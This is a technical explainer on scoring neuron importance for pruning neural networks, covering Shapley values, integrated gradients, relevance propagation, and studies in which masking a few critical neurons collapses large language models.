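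Sharing credit can also make an important group of neurons look unimportant. If 1,000 interchangeable neurons can each do a job alone, each gets a thousandth of the credit. A neuron that has no backup and accounts for half a per cent of performance has a value five times as high. A threshold between the two values would keep that neuron and remove all 1,000 interchangeable ones, so the network could no longer do their job.

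A value of 0 does not guarantee that a neuron is safe to remove either. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help the network if both are present or both are absent, but harm it if only one is present. Two neurons that write opposite vectors to the residual stream could behave like this. Suppose performance is 1 with both or neither and 0 with just one. The first neuron added lowers performance by 1 and the second raises it by 1, so each neuron's value, averaged over both orders, is 0. Removing both is safe, as these values suggest, and testing single removals would not show this. But a pruning method that removes a fixed number of neurons might remove only one of the two.

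The Shapley value also gives weight to networks that have lost far more neurons than a pruner plans to remove. Li and Cui (2019) show in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* that, for the inputs to a single neuron, a random order makes every number of active inputs equally likely. When the same method is applied to the neurons of a network, half of the weight falls on networks that have lost more than half of their neurons, even if the pruner plans to remove only 20%. Ghorbani and Zou also don't retrain the network after a removal, because doing so for every subset would take too much computation. Their values may therefore be a poor guide for someone who plans to use recovery finetuning.

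### Estimating the values from random orders

A network with thousands of neurons has far too many subsets to test, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a sample of orders. To remove a neuron, in their case an image filter, they replace its output with its average over a set of validation images, so that later layers still receive typical values. The method works as follows:

1. Put all the filters in a random order.
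2. Start with the full network and remove the filters in that order, measuring performance after each removal. Each drop is one sample of that filter's contribution. Removing filters gives the same average as adding them, because every order is as likely as its reverse.
3. Stop when performance falls below a chosen level, and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and the confidence interval around it.
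5. Repeat with new orders, but measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-highest average. Finish when there are none left.

The last step treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to keep playing. It stops sampling filters once they are clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for ordinary sampling. The two methods ranked the filters almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

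Stopping early cut computation by roughly another factor of ten. This suggests that the network usually failed after losing about a tenth of its filters, so the estimates come mostly from lightly pruned networks and are more relevant to pruning than one would expect from the formula alone. The bandit step is less suited to pruning because it concentrates on filters near the top-100 cutoff, while pruning requires finding the filters that contribute least.

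### Results on image classifiers

The main experiment, from 2020, used Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters and an accuracy of 74% on ImageNet. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ranking filters by neuron conductance, an attribution method based on integrated gradients, required removing about twice as many to cause the same drop in accuracy.

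The researchers also looked for filters that matter for a single class. They measured the share of that class's pictures that the network recognised, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four classes, including zebras and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters badly damaged recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. Removing the top 20 filters for carousels lowered accuracy on carousels to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance lowered it to 40%. Removing filters by Shapley value also damaged recognition of these classes more than removing those ranked highest by the effect of removing each filter alone.

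These tests remove the most valuable filters, so they don't show directly that the least valuable ones are expendable. Better evidence comes from a version of SqueezeNet that Ghorbani and Zou trained with dropout to tell men's faces from women's. Removing almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, did little harm, though removing the 30 most valuable still destroyed its performance.

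Filters with negative values lower performance, so removing them can improve a network. The original face classifier was right on only 54.7% of Black women in PPB, a set of faces balanced by sex and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% and raised average accuracy on the whole set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised the average to 88.7% after 105 were removed, many more than the Shapley method needed. Because the researchers chose the filters by their effect on PPB, the gain may be smaller on other faces.

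In another test, they looked for filters in Inception-v3 that help an attacker force a chosen wrong answer by making tiny changes to a picture. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74% to 67%. However, an attacker can still fool the pruned network with a new attack designed for it. The filters' Shapley values in this test had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's value depends heavily on the measure of performance.

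### The number of tests in a language model

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. The researchers used 1,000 random orders to calculate Shapley values for the 256 experts, each of which contains many neurons. They measured performance on arithmetic, recognising languages and naming capital cities.

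They then removed experts according to their value for arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K word problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the bottom five lowered it by 4% on average, and removing the bottom 70, or 27% of all experts, lowered it by 14%. Removing a single high-ranking expert did about as much damage as removing those 70, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The values were therefore useful for identifying which experts the model could do without, at least for large groups. Dixit and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from separate values whether two units do the same work.

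The calculation took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. With 256 experts and 1,000 orders, that is about one measurement every three seconds. At the same speed, testing the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take:

| Tests | Number of measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron once | 458,752 | 16 days |
| 1,000 random orders | 459 million | 44 years |
| Every pair | 105 billion | 10,000 years |
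| Every subset | $2^{458{,}752}$, a number with about 138,000 digits | Impossible |

Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than Mixtral, so each measurement would probably be faster, and the measurements could run in parallel on many processors. Early stopping would also reduce the computation needed for the random orders. Testing every subset would still be impossible.

One way to reduce the work is to value units larger than neurons. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates Shapley values for whole layers. It measures the model's performance with a limited number of combinations of layers removed, trains a small network to predict the results for other combinations, and estimates the values from these predictions. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) also values layers, but uses the values to decide how heavily to prune each one. Neither method identifies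 which neurons to remove within a layer.

Another way is to ignore interactions among more than two units. In the example with A, B and C, the pair A and C gains 1, and so does the pair B and C. All three together score only 1, so the trio gets a correction of −1. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the members, which gives A and B 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. Leaving out the correction gives A and B 1/2 each and C 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The ranking is still right, but A and B get three times the credit they should.

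*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this shortcut to prune attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. It calculates the values from how varied and how closely related the heads' attention patterns are, not from the model's performance. A low value is therefore only indirect evidence that a head can be removed without hurting performance.

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) finetuned three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for search tasks such as ranking passages, and studied pairs of feed-forward neurons in them. The interaction between two neurons is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone. For A and B, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The interaction corresponds to the terms for pairs of weights that Optimal Brain Damage left out. To save time, they estimated the interactions from second derivatives,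 using a score taken directly after each layer.

They used these estimates to sort the neurons into groups. Undoing the finetuning of one group lowered ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for groups formed by clustering similar activations. This suggests that interactions help identify neurons that matter together. However, the preprint's main text and appendix define the interaction with opposite signs, so it is unclear whether the grouped neurons depend on each other or can replace each other.

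Tests of pairs can also miss larger groups, such as the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes studies of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and other models that also analyze groups no larger than pairs of attention heads or experts, because a full analysis of all the units is intractable.

### Several features in two neurons

Even exact Shapley values would not assign each neuron to a single task, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or the name of a particular person in a text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to study how neurons represent features. When each feature was rare, the networks represented more features than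 they had neurons, which the researchers call superposition. This works because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

One of the networks had ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. With the shared features labelled P, Q and R, the code was:

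| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| P | On | On |
| Q | On | Off |
| R | Off | On |

Removing either neuron damages at least two features. Removing the first makes Q undetectable and P look like R, while removing the second makes R undetectable and P look like Q.

Suppose that recognising each feature when it is present is a separate task, worth 1. Recognising P takes both neurons, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for that task. Q depends only on the first neuron and R only on the second. The first neuron's values for P, Q and R are therefore 1/2, 1 and 0, and the second's are 1/2, 0 and 1. By additivity, each neuron has a total value of 1.5, which combines its credit from two tasks.

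Someone who needs the network only to recognise Q might remove the second neuron, which has a value of 0 for that task. The network would still recognise every Q, but it would also mistake every P for a Q. A test that uses only inputs containing Q can't detect this error. The class-specific scores for Inception-v3 can't reflect such errors either, because they count only pictures of the chosen class, but the researchers' separate check of overall accuracy could reveal them.

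Neurons shared more features as the features became rarer. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, it corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature had its own pair, removing one neuron would affect four of the ten features. Because each feature was so rare, removing the neuron might barely change average performance.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how far these results apply to real networks, though they report that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match single features. Mixtral's experts show some sharing between tasks on a much larger scale. In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them, while in later layers the important experts differed between arithmetic, language and factual knowledge. Removing an early expert is therefore likely to affect more than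 one ability, although this doesn't show superposition, because an expert could contain separate neurons for each task.

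## A 2026 test of seven importance scores

Shapley values for single neurons take too long to compute in a large language model, so people who prune these models use scores that are faster to compute and need a way to check them. In a July 2026 preprint from Lexsi Labs, Eswar and colleagues ranked the neuron rows of five language models in seven ways and tested each ranking by zeroing rows. They conclude that two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, find dispensable rows far better than scores based on weights or activations. Their data support this for integrated gradients. The evidence for relevance propagation is much weaker, because random rows from the same layers did slightly better than the rows it selected.

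### Lowest-first and highest-first removal

A good importance score should rank the rows a model can lose at the bottom and the rows it depends on at the top. For each score, Eswar and colleagues ran a lowest-first test, in which they zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity, which should stay low. In the highest-first test, they zeroed the same number of top-ranked rows, which should break the model. They did not retrain the models, so finetuning could not make up for a bad choice of rows.

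Researchers had already run such tests on image classifiers. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes removing neurons from two layers of a network, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy. In a dense layer, the order made little difference, perhaps because all its neurons were about equally important. A weak result therefore doesn't always mean the score is bad.

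The five models were Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, the researchers ranked the rows of all attention and feed-forward matrices together. They calculated the scores on 128 samples of Wikipedia text of at most 128 tokens each, which took less than 15 minutes per model on one GPU. They then measured perplexity on other text from the same collection, and accuracy on eight benchmarks.

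| Ranking | Score of a row |
|---|---|
| Random | A random number |
| Magnitude | The average size of its weights |
| Row-summed Wanda | The size of each weight times the typical size of its input, summed over the row |
| Mean activation | The average size of its output |
| Integrated gradients | Its share of the output, from gradients along a path |
| Relevance propagation | Its share of the output, passed back layer by layer |
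| Combination | The average of its ranks under the two attribution methods |

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge the effect of zeroing a row, which is a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

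Integrated gradients solves this by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline $x'$, usually zero, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few points. Eswar and colleagues used 16. For the example function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the steps are:

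1. Place 16 evenly spaced points between 0 and 2.
2. Calculate the gradient at each point. It is 1 at the eight points below 1 and 0 at the eight points above.
3. Average the gradients, which gives 0.5.
4. Multiply by the distance from the baseline, which is 2. The result is 1, the full change in the output.

With several inputs, the values add up to the total change in the output, but an input's value can still be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight path from the baseline, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets a value of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. But setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Pruning by these values would therefore wrongly remove $x_2$. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2.

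Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight path partly because no other single-path method always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derive the method from different axioms. These axioms concern how to divide up an output and don't guarantee that a row with a low value is safe to remove, so removal tests are useful.

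### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same. Its inventors designed it to score the pixels of a picture, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads in a transformer. Where a layer adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

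$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Real implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero.

An example network has inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 = 3$, and its output is $h_1 + 2h_2 = 10$.

1. Of the output of 10, $h_1$ contributed 4 and $h_2$ contributed 6, so these are their relevances.
2. Each input contributed half of $h_1$, so each receives 2 of its 4.
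3. The first input contributed two thirds of $h_2$ and the second contributed one third, so they receive 4 and 2 of its 6.
4. In total, $x_1$ has a relevance of 6 and $x_2$ has 4.

Setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by 6, and setting $x_2$ to zero would lower it by 4, so the relevances match the effects of removal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this match holds for purely linear networks.

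Transformers also need rules for activation functions and products. An activation function passes its relevance back unchanged, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). When a network multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP, the variant that Eswar and colleagues used, gives half of the relevance to each. You and colleagues show that the result can then depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, it is:

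| | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, calculated as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, calculated as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drop in output if set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A gated neuron multiplies two numbers. In the toy layer of the first section, neuron 3 adds 2.86 to the first entry of the stream. Equal splitting assigns 1.43 each to its gate and up sides, although zeroing either side's row removes the whole 2.86.

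You et al. also compared relevance scores for input words in BERT with the effect of removing each word. Scores from an older variant, which passes no relevance through the attention weights, matched the effects of removal better than AttnLRP's scores did. If the same is true of rows in larger models, another variant might have done better in the tests.

### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

The unpruned Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1% on the eight benchmarks. With 30% of its rows zeroed, the results were:

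| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest-ranked zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked zeroed | Accuracy, lowest-ranked zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| Row-summed Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
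| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% |

Even the combined ranking, which did best, multiplied perplexity by six and lowered accuracy by 28 points. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 9.2%. Zeroing only 10% of the rows by the combined ranking still raised perplexity to 16.2 and lowered average accuracy to 58.0%.

Part of the damage comes from removing individual rows rather than whole neurons. A feed-forward neuron needs both its gate row and its up row to work. If each row has a 30% chance of being zeroed at random, about 51% of neurons lose at least one of the two and are silenced.

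Perplexity also exaggerates the importance of some differences. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The last four models in the table had even higher perplexities. Using relevance propagation gave a perplexity about 900 times lower than random zeroing did, but both models scored near chance on the benchmarks.

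Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a case where judging scores by perplexity may even favour the wrong one. He pruned attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using two different scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The model pruned with one score was 20.5 points less accurate on average, but it predicted the text of worked solutions slightly better. This comparison had only three runs, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

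The combination also had the lowest perplexity on Qwen3-8B and the two smaller Llama models at 30% pruning, while integrated gradients did slightly better on Gemma-3-12B. At 10% pruning, the order reversed on Gemma. Zeroing the lowest-scoring rows by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2%, the same as in the unpruned model, while integrated gradients raised perplexity to 57.1. Gemma includes an image encoder, which is inactive on text. If the rows considered for pruning included the encoder's, mean activation and Wanda would have easily identified them as idle.

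### Repeatable but wrong

Researchers sometimes use repeatability as a quick check on a score, because a ranking that changes a lot with the calibration sample seems unreliable. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings of Llama-3.1-8B's rows based on 8 samples with rankings based on all 128. The middle columns give the correlation between the two rankings and the share of the lowest 30% of rows that stayed the same. The share follows from the overlap figures in the preprint.

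| Ranking | Rank correlation | Lowest-ranked rows in common | Perplexity at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-summed Wanda | 0.9998 | 99% | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 97% | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 86% | 97.8 |
| Combination | 0.945 | 84% | 66.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 78% | 830 |

The two most repeatable rankings were the worst at finding dispensable rows. A ranking can be repeatable without reflecting importance. Sorting rows by their position in the matrix, for example, would give the same ranking every time. Magnitude's ranking is also perfectly repeatable because it ignores the calibration data, but it did worse than random in the lowest-first test. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 128 raised Wanda's perplexity from 196,927 to 360,083, while that of integrated gradients fell from 122.8 to 97.8.

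Eswar and colleagues go further and write that repeatability isn't necessary for a valid ranking. Their results don't show this, because all five rankings were fairly repeatable. Mishra got an unrepeatable ranking when he silenced single feed-forward neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ranked them by the change in the model's loss. Rankings from two halves of the calibration data had a correlation of only 0.06, and the typical effect was smaller than the computer's rounding error, so such a ranking can't guide pruning. The correlation rose to 0.78 when he removed neurons in groups of 100. Testing large groups, as Eswar and colleagues do, therefore avoids a measurement problem that makes tests of single neurons almost useless.

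The choice of calibration text also mattered. Calibrating on general web text instead of Wikipedia raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 97.8 to 205.5 for integrated gradients and from 66.1 to 85.1 for the combination. Some of their advantage in the main test therefore came from calibration text that resembled the test text, though both still did far better than Wanda and mean activation.

### Which layers and which rows

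A single ranking for the whole model determines how many rows each layer loses as well as which rows it loses. To separate the two effects, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows but took the same number from each layer as the attribution method had. At 30%, the perplexities were:

| Model | Method | Rows chosen by the method | Random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,301 |
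| Llama-3.1-8B | Relevance propagation | 830 | 459 |
| Qwen3-8B | Integrated gradients | 229 | 3,239 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevance propagation | 724 | 649 |

Integrated gradients clearly helps choose rows within a layer, but relevance propagation does not, at least in the lowest-first test. There, relevance propagation's whole advantage over random zeroing comes from how many rows it removes from each layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing random rows across the whole model gave a perplexity of 762,286, while zeroing random rows but matching relevance propagation's count in each layer gave 459.

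Wanda's poor result probably has a similar cause. The original Wanda compares weights in the same row of a matrix, while Eswar and colleagues summed its scores over each row and compared the sums across the whole model. These sums depend heavily on the kind of matrix. Suppose, for illustration, that every weight in Llama-3.1-8B has a size of 0.01, and that inputs have a typical size of 1 for gate rows and 0.05 for down rows. A gate row has 4,096 inputs, so its score is about 41. A down row has 14,336 inputs, but its score is only about 7. The ranking would remove the down row first, although the feed-forward layer needs that row to write to one entry of the residual stream. Such a ranking could empty some matrices and leave others intact.

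The result is therefore evidence against this adaptation of Wanda, not against Wanda as people normally use it. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) adapts Wanda to neurons differently, by multiplying each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights. This product is closer to the size of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output, a score that worked fairly well in Lim and colleagues' tests on reasoning models.

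Mean activation can also be misleadingly high for gate rows. A gate row that outputs −5 on every token has a high mean activation, but SiLU reduces that output to nearly zero. Activations can still be informative when researchers compare them across tasks and rank neurons within each layer, as Siam and colleagues did with their mathematics and programming models. A fairer test of Wanda and mean activation would zero the lowest-scoring 30% of rows in each matrix separately.

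Eswar and colleagues also tried removing only the rows that both attribution methods ranked in the lowest 30%. On Llama-3.1-8B this gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the unpruned model. But by their overlap figures, only about 20% of all rows meet this condition. The result is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where zeroing only the lowest 5% of rows in the combined ranking raised perplexity to 12.6. The overlap should contain all of those rows. Zeroing more rows could in principle undo some of the damage, but a result this surprising needs replication.

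Zeroing the rows that only relevance propagation ranked in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28.0. The researchers compare this with 66.1 for the combined ranking and suggest that disagreement between methods is informative. However, these rows make up only about 10% of the model, and zeroing the lowest 10% by the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 16.2.

### Subtracting perplexities

Eswar and colleagues summarise both tests in one number, the validity gap, which is the perplexity in the highest-first test minus the perplexity in the lowest-first test. Highest-first perplexities run into the millions, so the lowest-first perplexity hardly affects the gap. For integrated gradients, the gap is 1,400,000 minus 97.8, and it would be almost the same if the lowest-first perplexity were 1,000.

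By this measure, mean activation scores higher than integrated gradients on Llama-3.2-1B, with a gap of 1.67 million compared with 0.82 million. But zeroing the rows that mean activation ranked as unimportant gave a perplexity of 93,828, compared with 603 for integrated gradients. A random ranking should have a gap of about zero, but its gap on Gemma-3-12B was about minus 3 billion.

Taking logarithms before subtracting would work better, because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token. For Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, the two measures give:

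| Ranking | Validity gap | Difference in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Combination | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Mean activation | 790,875 | 1.9 |
| Row-summed Wanda | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Random | −116,854 | −0.2 |

The logarithms support the researchers' main conclusion more clearly than the researchers' own measure does, because they separate the attribution methods from the rest and are close to zero for random zeroing.

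The highest-first test is also more informative with fewer rows, because zeroing any 30% destroys the model. Zeroing the highest-scoring 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows gave a perplexity of about 653,000 with integrated gradients, 715,000 with mean activation and 38,100 with Wanda. Zeroing a random 5% gave 101 in one set of runs and 5,647 in another. Mean activation is thus about as good as integrated gradients at finding the rows whose removal does the most damage, but it fails to find the rows that can be safely removed, which is what pruning requires.

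### Networks in unfamiliar states

Zeroing many rows in a removal test can push a network into states that never occurred in training. The network may then fail because those states are unfamiliar, even if the rows carried little information. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about tests that alter an image's pixels.

Eswar and colleagues reply that both tests zero the same number of rows, so any general disruption from zeroing cancels out when they subtract one result from the other. They add that random zeroing, which serves as a baseline for the damage done without any information about importance, doesn't produce the large positive gaps that the attribution methods do.

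The subtraction argument is weak because the shock probably depends on which rows are zeroed. Zeroing a gate row turns off one neuron, while zeroing a down row stops a whole layer from writing to one entry of the residual stream. The comparison with random rows with matched layer counts is a better answer because it makes the shock more similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients still did 13 times better than those random rows. Replacing each row's output with its average, as Ghorbani and Zou did with image filters, would reduce the shock further.

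How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is to prune a model without retraining it, the shock counts as real damage, because the network will be used in that unfamiliar state. But a test of what the rows do has to separate the shock from the loss of information.

### Different rows with the same effect

In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues zeroed selected rows to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Zeroing the rows selected by either integrated gradients or relevance propagation raised the refusal rate for hateful requests from 49% to more than 80%. However, of the rows in either method's top 1%, only about 6% were in both. Zeroing either set was enough to produce the change, so neither set can be the only mechanism behind it.

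## Models that fail when a few neurons are removed

Removing four particular neurons together makes Llama-3.2-1B fail. Qin and colleagues found such groups, some with only three neurons, in all 21 language models they tested. The models came from five families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Its headline figures need some correction, but the basic finding holds up well.

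### Adding noise and masking neurons in order

The search for critical neurons has two stages. The first looks for neurons whose activations change a lot when the input changes:

1. Run the model on a passage of 30 tokens from Wikipedia and record every activation.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, and record the activations again. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Score each neuron by the average size of the change.

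If $A_s(x)$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on input $x$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise in run $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \lvert A_s(x) - A_s(x + 5\epsilon_i) \rvert$$

The score uses absolute changes, so it favours neurons with very large activations. A neuron that falls from 800 to 600 scores 200, while one that falls from 4 to 0 scores only 4.

The second stage masks neurons, which means setting their outputs to zero. It masks the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and stops when perplexity has risen at least tenfold. These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

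| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.75 | 96,400 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

If Gemma-7B guessed at random, its perplexity would be about 256,000, the size of its vocabulary. The masked model did far worse because it was confidently wrong, typically giving the correct token a probability of about 10⁻²². The paper's abstract attributes this rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that model's perplexity rose by only about three. Qwen2.5-32B was much more robust, and even masking its top 1,000 neurons raised its perplexity less than a hundredfold.

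Because the search only tests neurons in rank order, the group it finds may include some that don't matter. Qin and colleagues ruled this out for two small models by testing every subset of each model's group. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to about 387,000, while masking any three raised it to at most 30.2.

The researchers also tested three models with about 70 billion weights on seven benchmarks, and after masking all three scored exactly zero on all of them. These zeros show that the models could no longer write usable answers, but not that they had lost particular knowledge or skills. To score on the programming benchmark, an answer only had to contain recognisable code, whether or not the code worked. On the mathematics benchmark MGSM, it needed at least two signs of mathematical reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol and the word "therefore".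 Some scores were strangely low even before masking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 18.7% on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%, probably because it had only 50 tokens in which to reason and answer. But the masked models' replies leave little doubt that they were broken. When asked for the capital of France, two produced rows of backslashes and the third produced a jumble of symbols.

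*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, a 2025 preprint, reports a similar collapse in models that process both images and text. In one setting, four critical neurons were in the second and second-to-last layers, regardless of which object the test pictures showed. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

### Three neurons out of how many?

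Qin and colleagues describe their result as three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion. They don't define "neuron", and the total doesn't match any usual definition. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 feed-forward neurons each, or about 2.4 million. Counting every row of every attention and feed-forward matrix gives about 6.9 million. The 1.1 billion figure is also far below the model's 72 billion weights, although Qin and colleagues describe the three neurons as a share of the model's parameters, or weights, in their conference slides.

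Most of the critical neurons are in the down matrices of the first and last few layers. Each is probably a row of the matrix, which produces one of the layer's outputs to the residual stream, rather than a feed-forward neuron. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 such outputs. Three of them are therefore about one in 218,000, whereas the paper's count gives one in 385 million. Three rows together contain about 89,000 weights.

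The correction makes the share less extreme, but it doesn't explain the collapse. Three random rows of the same kind would make up the same share, but masking a small number of random neurons has almost no effect.

### Neurons that are active on every task

Ji, Chen and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (ICML 2026). They define a neuron as a row or column of an attention or feed-forward matrix, which gives Llama-3.1-8B about 1.25 million neurons.

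The researchers gave each model four prompts: an exam question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the model's answer and listed the most active neurons in each matrix. Only neurons on all four lists became candidates. This is a strict condition, because if each list held 1% of the neurons and the lists were unrelated, only one neuron in 100 million would be on all four.

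They then masked growing shares of the candidates, starting with the most active, until the model failed. They call the resulting group keystone neurons. These made up 0.002% to 0.24% of all neurons, and masking them reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks in every model. The table compares this with masking the same number of random neurons. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and perplexity is measured on web text.

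| Model | Neurons masked | MATH500, original | MATH500, random masked | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, random masked | Perplexity, keystone masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 49.6% | 48.6% | 11.8 | 11.8 | 522 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 74.8% | 68.8% | 12.4 | 13.8 | 18,824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 126 | 84.8% | 68.0% | 33.3 | 189 | 20,981 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 94.2% | 63.8% | 15.7 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

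Random masking lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score by 30 points, though its accuracy on exam questions stayed the same. Still, it took masking 144,064 random neurons to bring Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero on all four benchmarks, about 1,600 times as many as the keystone group. Masking the neurons with the largest weights did more damage than random masking but didn't cause a complete collapse. Ji and colleagues didn't report masking neurons that are as active as the keystone neurons on one task but less active on the others, which would show whether activity across tasks is what matters.

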